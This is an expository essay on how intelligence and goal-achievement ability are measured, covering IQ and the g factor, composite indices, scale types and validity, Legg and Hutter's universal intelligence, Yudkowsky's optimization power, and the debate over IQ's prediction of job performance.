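# Measuring the General Ability to Achieve Goals: Single Intelligence Scores, Broader Indicators and Sudden Jumps

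## Two meanings of intelligence, and what a measure has to do

Measures of intelligence quantify how well a person, group or machine can think, or how much it can get done. The best known is IQ, a score on a set of mental tests. Test-makers set the population average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. AI researchers publish comparable single scores for AI models, based on the models' results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to many models. Forecasters often take a rise in such a score to mean that models will be able to accomplish more.

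That reading combines two meanings of "intelligence", which the writer Magnus Vinding separated in 2022. The first is individual cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, remembering and learning. The second is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Vinding illustrates the difference with putting up a large building and sending a spaceship to the Moon. Both take a great deal of thought, but they also need machines, materials and many people working to one plan. A clearer name for the first meaning is *cognitive ability*. The second is *goal-achievement ability*, meaning how well an agent, group or society can bring about a wide range of valued outcomes with the tools and resources it has.

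### Why forecasters need to keep them apart

Psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) cites a 1997 definition, signed by 52 professors, that lists reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought and quick learning. The paper finds such lists too loose and proposes defining intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual and cognitive processes. This definition mentions goals but still covers only what happens in one person's mind. Computer scientists often use a wider sense. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, defined intelligence by how well an agent reaches its goals across many different environments. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, combined the two senses when he called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the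 world" (quoted in Matuschak's note *Rich Sutton*).

Few people dispute that cognitive ability is part of the ability to achieve goals, but they disagree about how large a part it is. Those who think it is nearly the whole will expect machines that outthink people to outdo them at everything soon afterwards. Vinding thinks it is a modest part because tools and institutions matter so much, and anyone who shares that view will expect other factors to keep limiting results.

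Many forecasts don't address this disagreement. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* defines artificial general intelligence as a machine that no human can beat at any cognitive task. The definition covers only cognitive tasks, yet many people expect such a machine to set off an "intelligence explosion". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that an AI better than humans at designing AI would improve its own intelligence, which would make it better at further improvements. That loop runs through AI design, which is a cognitive skill. Concluding that economic output would explode too requires the further assumption that a shortage of thinking was the main thing holding the economy back. This may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

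Vinding compares switching between the two meanings to a motte-and-bailey argument, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a safe one when challenged. The safe claim is that more intelligence means, by definition, more ability to achieve goals. The bold claim is that a machine with better cognitive skills thereby improves in every other ability. Vinding does not object to the wide definition as long as its users remember how much it differs from anything an IQ test measures.

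In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then saw that this equated intelligence with power and made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that lead many people to cooperate. He sees no strong connection between power and the way AI models are now getting smarter, through training on tasks such as coding. He therefore expects automated firms to beat their competitors in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone else. A reader replied that thousands of near-identical copies of a far more capable model could provide this cooperation themselves. This is a serious reply, but it relies on copying, shared goals and opportunities to act, which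 a test of how well one model reasons doesn't measure.

Some theorists deliberately equate the wide sense of intelligence with power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a leading theorem that defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and points out that an agent could seek this kind of power from a selfless wish to benefit humanity. A measure of the ability to achieve goals therefore does not show which goals an agent will pursue. Cognitive ability alone also does not determine how much a system matters in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a system of limited ability can have large consequences if people deploy it widely or give it a critical job.

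### Three families of measure

A tape measure gives a person's height directly, but no instrument does the same for mathematical reasoning. Researchers have to infer it from performance, and one way is to treat it as a *latent trait*, a quantity that they estimate from scores by means of a statistical model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the logic for AI models. If several benchmarks all draw on mathematical reasoning, their scores should share a common signal, apart from the errors peculiar to each. In its simplest form the model is

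score on test *i* = *λᵢT* + *eᵢ*,

where *T* is the trait, *λᵢ* is how strongly test *i* depends on it, and *eᵢ* is everything else that affects that test. Modern IQ scores rest on models of this general type. So does the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, which stitches results from many benchmarks onto one scale and so allows a comparison between models that took different tests.

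A *composite index* also ends in one number, but its parts need not rise and fall together. Its makers choose several indicators because each matters, then combine them with weights that they select or estimate. One example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for countries. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin to show the calculation. Life expectancy there was 60.8 years in 2023, and UNDP's scale runs from 20 to 85 years, so Benin's health score is (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. Similar steps give 0.396 for education and, after taking logarithms, 0.550 for income. The index is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product), which is 0.515. A plain average would be higher, at 0.525, because the geometric mean falls when scores are uneven.

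UNDP chose the 85-year limit and the equal weights for health and income; the data don't require either. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that a single number, though easier to read than many separate ones, can hide serious failings in some dimensions. The alternative is to report the three scores side by side, as an *ability profile* does for separate abilities. A profile avoids disputes about weights but often gives no overall winner.

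An *output measure* counts what someone accomplished, such as projects completed, money earned or a nation's production, rather than measuring abilities directly. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI progress, partly because their importance is plain. A doubling of unemployment clearly matters, but it is hard to know whether to care about a capability index reaching 300. However, output depends on much besides the ability of the person or model. Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, so his wealth was a very poor measure of his ability.

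### What the numbers allow one to say

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the standard account of which claims different kinds of number can support. A claim is sound only if it stays true under every relabelling of the values that keeps all the information the scale holds.

| Scale | Everyday example | Permitted relabelling | Claim it can support |
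|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any that keeps the order | "A is better than B" |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | "Progress was faster this year than last" |
| Ratio | Length in metres | Multiply by a positive constant | "A is twice as able as B" |

The zero points of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are conventions, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. Equal differences on one scale are equal on the other, since every rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit.

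If a test's scores only show how models rank, they can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose the best AI model scores 10, 20 and 35 in three successive years. The gains are 10 and then 15, so progress seems to be accelerating. But the base-10 logarithms of those scores, 1.00, 1.30 and 1.54, rank the models in the same order, so they are an equally valid measure. On that scale the gains are 0.30 and then 0.24, and progress seems to be slowing.

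Stevens thought that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales", and he did not want to outlaw averaging such scores, since the averages often lead to fruitful results. They mislead to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Lewis argues that the steps in IQ are equal only by stipulation, because test-makers fit people's ranks to a bell curve and then read the distances off the curve. Scores for AI models also lack a natural zero. Epoch AI first scored the model GPT-5 at 2.7 on its single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and now scores it at 150, only because Epoch AI changed the units. *Frontier Lag* (2026) accordingly treats the index as good for comparing models but not for stating how capable a model is in absolute terms.

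### Validity

A number can be on a perfect ratio scale and still measure the wrong thing. *Validity* is the extent to which evidence supports a proposed interpretation of a score. It applies to a particular use of a test, so a mathematics exam may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course but a poor one for judging their teacher.

The two main ways a test score can mislead are that the test may leave out part of what its users care about, or it may measure something extra. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both from AI. AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so success on it would not predict success with larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a set format, so a model can lose marks for formatting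 even when its reasoning is right. Researchers look for such faults by checking whether scores correlate with other tests of the same ability (*convergent validity*) and correlate less with tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*). For a forecaster, the most important property is *predictive validity*, which is how well scores predict performance outside the test.

Few AI benchmarks come with much of this evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of validity. Among those that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks consisted of complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, and benchmarks from 2025 and 2026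 may be better. Even so, most of these papers did not establish that a system that can answer the test questions can also do real work.

How much validity a claim needs depends on the scale it requires. Lewis describes two links, one from the score to whatever the test measures, and another from there to what people care about. Both links can be loose if the claim is only that one person is better than another. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. Concluding that the first is 50% better requires both links to be almost as exact as a physical law. Sprinting comes close to that standard, because a time over 100 metres is very nearly what people mean by being fast. Running speed also helps a footballer, but nobody supposes that skill at football grows in proportion to it.

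### Thresholds and jumps

Football also shows that results can differ much more than ability. Lewis notes that the greatest players do not run ten times faster or kick the ball ten times harder than ordinary professionals, yet they can earn at least ten times as much and win at least ten times as many championships.

A *threshold* is a level of ability beyond which further gains in ability bring much larger gains in results. Software that flies an aircraft might have one. Raising its reliability from 90% to 99% could still leave it useless, with nearly all its value coming from the last fraction of a percent. A *jump* is a rapid rise in an indicator, such as a test score or a company's revenue, to far above its earlier trend. Unlike a jump, a threshold concerns only how results depend on ability, not how quickly either changes.

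A threshold and a jump can each occur without the other. If the flight software improved gradually over twenty years until it passed its threshold, and airlines adopted it one route at a time, charts of air travel might show no jump. A score can also jump without any threshold, either because ability itself rose suddenly or because of the test's design.

Both kinds of claim compare the sizes of changes, so both need at least an interval scale. If an ability scale only gives an order, stretching or compressing the axis can turn a sharp bend in results into a straight line, or a straight line into a bend. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* illustrates the difficulty for jumps with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A sudden gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. The new model may be much better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may have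 been very similar and all required one skill that earlier models lacked. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at which problems the model solved to tell them apart.

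## Formal definitions of the ability to achieve goals

An exact measure of the ability to achieve goals must specify which goals count and how much each one counts. Test-makers decide both when they choose their questions. A few theorists have instead tried to specify them in a formula that applies to any agent, human or machine. The two best-known attempts are *universal intelligence*, from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and *optimization power*, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody can calculate either one exactly for a real person or AI model, but the formulas make explicit the choices that ordinary tests leave hidden, so people can debate them.

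### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a mathematical form to each part of its informal definition of intelligence, which is about reaching goals across many environments. An *agent* is anything that takes in signals and responds with actions, and an *environment* is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment supplies an observation and a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses its next action. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent wins both whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. The agent should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

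Agents in this framework always try to collect reward. Since the environment determines what earns it, the same set-up can represent winning at chess, solving a puzzle or almost any other goal. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*. The symbols have these meanings:

- *E* is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate, in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
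- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect, on average, in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes *μ* on a chosen computer, which theorists call the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

*K* is a measure of complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a very short program can print it with a loop. A long random string has a high *K*, because usually no description of it is much shorter than the string itself.

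The weights have to be unequal, since nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They point out that IQ tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

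Breadth matters a great deal under this definition. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it earns a high reward in only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, since it can learn something in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter are unsure where a human would rank, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, would score highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by 2^(−*K*), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in general.

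### How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

A toy example with three environments shows how much an agent's score depends on the weights. Agent A does badly in the first environment and well in the other two, while agent B does the reverse. The environment with the shortest program on the first machine has the longest program on the second.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | *K* and weight, machine 1 | *K* and weight, machine 2 |
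|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 (0.5) | 3 (0.125) |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 (0.25) | 2 (0.25) |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 (0.125) | 1 (0.5) |
| Total score of A | | | 0.4375 | 0.70 |
| Total score of B | | | 0.475 | 0.25 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.4375, and B leads with 0.475. On machine 2, A leads by 0.70 to 0.25, although neither agent has changed.

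Changing the reference machine can alter how agents rank under Legg and Hutter's measure, as they acknowledged in 2007. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes *K* by no more than the length of that program. This is trivial compared with the complexity of a very long string, so for many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. But *K* is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a difference of 10 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 1,024.

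Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score almost without limit. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they construct an environment that looks like a mixture of all the others while the agent keeps to the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it takes nearly all the weight in the score. An agent that does nothing can then score as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, which gets the highest possible score when the test uses its own reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the test uses another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

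Prediction does not have this problem. A program that predicts the next digit in a sequence sees the true digit whatever it guessed, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial assumptions imply that any departure from a routine would be disastrous, it may never try one and so never discover that the assumptions were wrong. Forcing the agent to explore more would help, but Leike and Hutter warn that this can mean taking actions the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Exploration would also improve only the agent, and the weights in the test would be just as arbitrary as before.

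Defenders of the measure reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural. Legg and Hutter suggested using a simple machine, and expected a switch between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) applies this idea in a test that samples environments from one simple reference machine. The test ranked several learning programs in a sensible order, and small changes to the machine had little effect on the results.

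"Natural" is hard to define. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried to find a neutral average over all machines, based on how easily each can imitate the others, and found that no stable average exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines with a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but someone must then choose the standard. The practical test therefore shows that a reasonable convention can give steady rankings for the agents and machines that Legg and Veness tried, but not that the convention is the right one.

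Dropping the weights would not work either. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents that behave differently, the first does better in some computable environment and the second does better in another, so without weights no agent is ever better overall. Legg and Hutter rely on the same fact to answer critics who cite the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which, roughly, no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. That average counts every problem equally, whereas universal intelligence gives some problems more weight than others.

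Even if everyone agrees on the machine, the weights may suit a forecaster poorly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on those below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. Running a hospital or designing a factory takes far more than 100 bits to describe. An agent could therefore score highly because it is good at very simple games, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it could do such work.

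### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure avoids the sum over all environments and asks how unlikely a particular achievement was. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from October 2008, he starts with all the possible outcomes and ranks them by the agent's preferences. The next step is to count how many are at least as good as the outcome the agent actually achieved. Optimization power in bits is

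log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose a workshop has 1,024 possible layouts. A manager who finds the best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If the manager finds the fourth best, four layouts are at least as good, so the target is 1 in 256, or 8 bits. The worst layout scores 0 bits, because every layout is at least as good.

The measure is attractive because it needs only a ranking of outcomes. An agent can't raise its score by declaring that it cares twice as much about everything, and agents with quite different preferences can receive scores in the same unit. However, bits have no fixed relation to value. Moving from the fourth-best layout to the best adds 2 bits whether it saves the workshop a few pence or rescues it from bankruptcy. Yudkowsky mentions an imaginary switch that determines whether the world is saved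 or destroyed, which takes only one bit to set correctly.

The measure also depends on a judgement about which outcomes to count. Simple counting assumes that all 1,024 layouts are equally likely if nobody plans anything. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this assumption explicit by using a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If furniture movers would produce the best layout a quarter of the time without planning, choosing it shows only 2 bits of optimization. The definition does not supply the default distribution, which has much the same role as the reference machine in universal intelligence.

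A commenter named Toby also objected that small targets can be easy to hit. Suppose an agent must produce 10 million binary digits. If no two neighbouring digits may be the same, only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. If the digits must instead form a music file of a pleasant song, far more sequences qualify and success scores fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the first problem, while writing a good song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that people find the first problem easy only because they see the pattern at once. An agent that had to try sequences at random, told only "yes" or "no" each time, would find the alternating digits harder. This is a fair defence of the number as a measure of how improbable the result was, but it also implies that the number does not measure how much thinking the result took.

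### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as Deep Blue. He includes "efficient" because an agent with enough attempts can hit a tiny target without much skill. Natural selection has produced remarkable organisms, but Yudkowsky thinks human engineers would do overwhelmingly better with the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. He therefore proposed dividing an agent's optimization power by the resources it used.

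Simply dividing bits by resources used gives odd results even when there is only one resource. An agent that tries 1,024 random layouts from a very large set can expect to find roughly a 10-bit one, and with 2,048 tries it can expect about 11 bits. The method is still random guessing, but its bits per try have nearly halved. Yudkowsky gives the opposite case, in which one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he suspects that the second mind is better designed. Its target was about a trillion times smaller, and it used only twice the computation.

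When there are several resources, the division needs a common unit. Suppose two programs both achieve 20 bits. Program P uses 4 units of processor time and 1 of memory, while program Q uses 1 unit of processor time and 3 of memory. If all units count equally, P has used 5 and Q has used 4, so Q is more efficient. If a unit of memory counts double, P has used 6 and Q has used 7, so P is more efficient. Someone has to set an exchange rate between the resources before the programs can be ranked, and for resources such as memories, skills or trust it is hard to say what a unit would be.

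### Can economics supply the definition?

Economists measure efficiency for a living, and one of them, Robin Hanson, was the main critic of these proposals. Hanson first asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also let people bring about things that would otherwise be unlikely. He then objected that dividing by total resources makes little sense, and recommended a *production function*, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. In the case of the two programs this might be

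*Y* = *f*(*c*, *m*, *s*),

where *Y* is output, *c* is processor time, *m* is memory and *s* stands for the design of the program. An economist can then ask how much *Y* rises when one of these changes and the others stay fixed. There is no need to add processor time to memory, because each has its own place in the function.

Yudkowsky replied on 29 October 2008 in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, asking whether Hanson's approach was really less naive, since the extra output from an extra unit of input is also a ratio. Hanson's argument is stronger here because a production function, unlike a single ratio of totals, can allow for returns that shrink as inputs grow, as they do in the random search.

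Yudkowsky's stronger objection is that the output the function measures is hard to quantify. Unlike a factory's output, the products of thought usually do not come in interchangeable units. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and it is hard to say how many units of output an original essay contains. Market prices would convert everything into money, but Yudkowsky argued that this only passes the problem on to whoever sets the prices, such as hedge funds. If the funds value things stupidly, the measure of intelligence will be wrong too. Prices also cannot show how intelligent a whole economy is, because a more capable economy might set them differently.

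He also wanted a definition that an observer could apply from outside, without knowing in advance what an agent wants or how it ought to use its resources. Suppose a mind would give up two units of processor time for one unit of memory. An observer can't tell from this trade whether memory is really twice as valuable or the mind is half as good at using processor time as it should be. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, had pointed out that a well-run mind would balance its resources until moving a little from one task to another brought no gain. But an observer who assumes the mind is well run is already assuming part of what the definition is meant to measure.

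Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson produced a finished measure. Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", and said he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, in which some pairs of agents have no ranking. An agent that achieves more with the same resources would rank higher, but programs P and Q, which achieve the same result with different mixtures of resources, could not be ranked against each other. Hanson's method works well where people already agree on what the output is, as they do for many economic goods, but it provides no way to decide which outputs to care about. He later predicted an explosion of "betterness" to mock forecasts that rest on very broad notions of intelligence.

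### Whose goals, and whose tools?

Goal-achievement ability concerns *valued* outcomes, and neither formula has a term for what people value. Universal intelligence weights environments by program length. If an environment rewards an agent for curing a disease, a short addition to its program can reverse the rewards, so that the agent earns most by letting the disease spread. The two environments are almost equally complex, so they have similar weights. This is reasonable for a measure of how capable an agent is of anything, good or bad. A forecaster who cares about medicine or housing would have to replace the weights with ones that reflect those concerns, and would then face the same arguments as anyone who builds a composite index. Legg and Hutter partly concede this, remarking that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. They say a more accurate framework would have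 a separate goal system, which they fold into the environment for convenience.

Yudkowsky's measure uses the agent's own preferences, which may have nothing to do with anyone else's. An observer could also invent preferences to fit the facts. If 30 coin tosses land in a particular order, one could claim that the coin "wanted" exactly that order and credit it with 30 bits. To prevent this, Yudkowsky attributes goals to a system only if doing so shortens the total description of its behaviour. This rules out the coin, but it makes the measure depend again on program length, and therefore on the language chosen for the description.

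Tools raise a different problem, because Legg and Hutter's formula works whether they count as part of the agent or part of the environment, and it gives no rule for choosing. If an engineer's simulation software counts as part of the agent, it raises the engineer's universal intelligence by improving performance in every environment where simulation helps. If it counts as part of the environment, any other agent there can use it too, so the engineer gets no special credit for it.

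They reject any adjustment for efficiency, which they call "superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Dividing by brain size would give the rat the higher score. Their approach fits goal-achievement ability, which includes an agent's resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise counts resources, information and better cognition as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. Yudkowsky's division is meant to isolate how skilfully an agent uses its resources, which is closer to cognitive ability.

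One commenter described wealth as outsourced intelligence, since a person who buys a phone benefits from its designers' thinking. The buyer does benefit, but a forecaster still needs to know where an advantage comes from. Suppose engineer F achieves 20 bits with expensive software and 10 without it, while engineer G, who doesn't have the software, achieves 12. F is more able with the equipment they each have, but G does better when neither uses the software, so F's lead could disappear as soon as G bought a copy. Both comparisons are legitimate, and a single score that mixed them would hide how much F's lead depends on the software.

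IQ tests come close to the comparison with equal equipment, since everyone gets the same questions and time, with no outside help. Their results don't necessarily apply to other kinds of mind. Yudkowsky cautioned that evidence on the market value of IQ covers only differences among humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund.

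## What IQ summarises, and how much of people's success it predicts

An IQ test may ask a person to define words, repeat digits backwards, complete visual patterns and solve arithmetic problems. Adding up scores on such different questions makes sense only because people who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and found that school marks and ratings of "common sense" followed it too.

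### From a table of correlations to one factor

A correlation (*r*) of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other along a straight line. Suppose a large group of people take four tests, with these invented results:

| | Vocabulary | Patterns | Arithmetic | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
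| Patterns | | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | | | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | | | | 1 |

*Factor analysis* is a method for finding a small number of latent traits that would reproduce such a table. Here a single trait is enough. If vocabulary has a *loading* of 0.8 on it, patterns 0.7, arithmetic 0.6 and digit memory 0.5, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and patterns is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychologists call this trait the *g factor*, or general intelligence.

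The square of a test's loading is the share of the differences in people's scores that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for digit memory. The average over the four tests is about 44%, so narrower abilities and measurement error account for more than half of the differences. A plain total of the four scores correlates 0.87 with g, which is higher than for any single test, because the peculiarities of the separate tests partly cancel out. An IQ score is a total of this kind, so it estimates g imperfectly.

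Real tests don't fit a single factor neatly. Verbal tests, for instance, correlate more with each other than with spatial ones. According to *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions* (Geary, 2025), psychologists now accept a hierarchy with narrow skills such as arithmetic at the bottom, broad abilities such as mathematics in the middle, and general ability at the top. They still disagree about what general ability is.

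### Three explanations of g

Spearman thought all intellectual activity shared one fundamental function, or group of functions. On this view, some property of the brain affects performance on every test, and people who have more of it do better at everything.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains thousands of small, independent processes, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Vocabulary uses 64% of the processes, patterns 49%, arithmetic 36% and digit memory 25%. Two tests then correlate only because they use some of the same processes, and the expected correlation is the square root of the product of their two percentages. For vocabulary and patterns that is √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56. The other five pairs also match the table exactly, so we cannot tell from the table whether Spearman or Thomson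 is right.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called *mutualism*, in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words and finds written arithmetic problems easier to follow, while practising arithmetic may improve concentration when reading. In a simplified version with two abilities, the final level of each is its own independent starting value plus 0.3 times the final level of the other. The two then correlate at (2 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55 across people, even though they have no common cause.

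A g factor therefore does not prove that one mechanism exists. The three explanations also imply different effects from improving someone's abilities. Under Spearman's, improving the common cause would improve performance on every task. Under Thomson's, improving one process would help only with the tasks that use it. Under mutualism, the benefits could spread gradually as a child develops. The truth may combine these explanations. Geary suggests that g may be just a summary of differences at several levels, from brain networks down to the connections between cells, so two people could reach similar scores with different strengths and weaknesses.

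Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, makes the more basic criticism that the field has defined, measured and explained intelligence circularly. Alfred Binet, who devised the first IQ test in France, wanted its results to agree with outside judgements such as teachers' assessments. Akbay argues that later researchers then relied too heavily on correlations between tests. By contrast, better thermometers helped physicists understand temperature, which helped them build better thermometers. If test-makers aim for agreement with teachers, some of the link between IQ and success at school is built in. The objection is weaker for job performance or earnings decades later, which test-makers could not have known when they chose the questions.

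### Job performance

Much of the evidence on how well mental tests predict achievement comes from employers. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary that put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Thousands of later papers cited it. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) argued that general ability predicts performance within an occupation better than job experience or any other ability or trait.

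The figure of 0.51 is not a raw correlation. Schmidt and Hunter raised it to allow for errors in the performance measures, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. They also corrected for *range restriction*. If a company hires only people with high scores, its staff differ little in ability, so the correlation among them will be lower than it would be among all the applicants. The simplest correction is

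corrected *r* = *Ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)),

where *U* is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that researchers had been using values of *U* that were far too large. About 80% of the studies in a typical summary tested existing employees, whom the company had chosen in some other way, such as by interview. But the values of *U* came from studies of applicants, where the test itself may have decided who got the job. If a company hires the top half of applicants on the test, the standard deviation of scores falls to 0.60 of its original value. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if the company hires by a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, about the highest correlation they could find, the standard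 deviation normally stays at 0.90 or more of its original value. They decided not to correct for range restriction for cognitive ability, and estimated its validity at 0.31.

Hunter had estimated that test scores among workers in a given job varied only 0.67 times as much as in the whole working population. The formula above raises 0.31 to about 0.44 with that ratio, but only to 0.34 with a ratio of 0.90. Another part of the gap between 0.31 and 0.51 comes from the choice of jobs, since Schmidt and Hunter's figure was for jobs of medium complexity. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that Sackett and colleagues combined simple and complex jobs, although ability matters more in complex ones.

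*A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023) defends Hunter's ratio. Most of the evidence came from the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery, whose manual gives the standard deviation for every group of workers. Hunter used those figures, so he had measured how narrow the range was. Ones and Viswesvaran also cite earlier reviews in which studies of applicants and of existing employees gave similar correlations, which would be surprising if only the applicant studies had a serious problem. They accept that applicants for one job vary about 10% less than the whole workforce. Allowing for this, the formula gives about 0.40.

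Sackett and colleagues answered other critics in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*. They said they favour correcting for range restriction whenever researchers have the information to do it, but that studies often don't report how the company originally chose its staff. The argument continued in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. Some of the disagreement depends on which group the correlation is meant to describe. An employer choosing among applicants needs the correlation for applicants, but someone who wants to know how people of every level of ability would perform in the job needs the correlation for the whole workforce. That figure will be higher, but it can't be measured directly because no company hires at random.

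Newer data suggest a weaker link between general cognitive ability and job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) discuss an earlier version of this work in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The earlier version's researchers suspected that the link had weakened because there are now fewer manufacturing jobs and performance includes more teamwork. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that modern work is more complex and should demand more ability. They also suspect that recent studies are unrepresentative, because researchers had regarded the main question as settled and may have published mostly surprising results.

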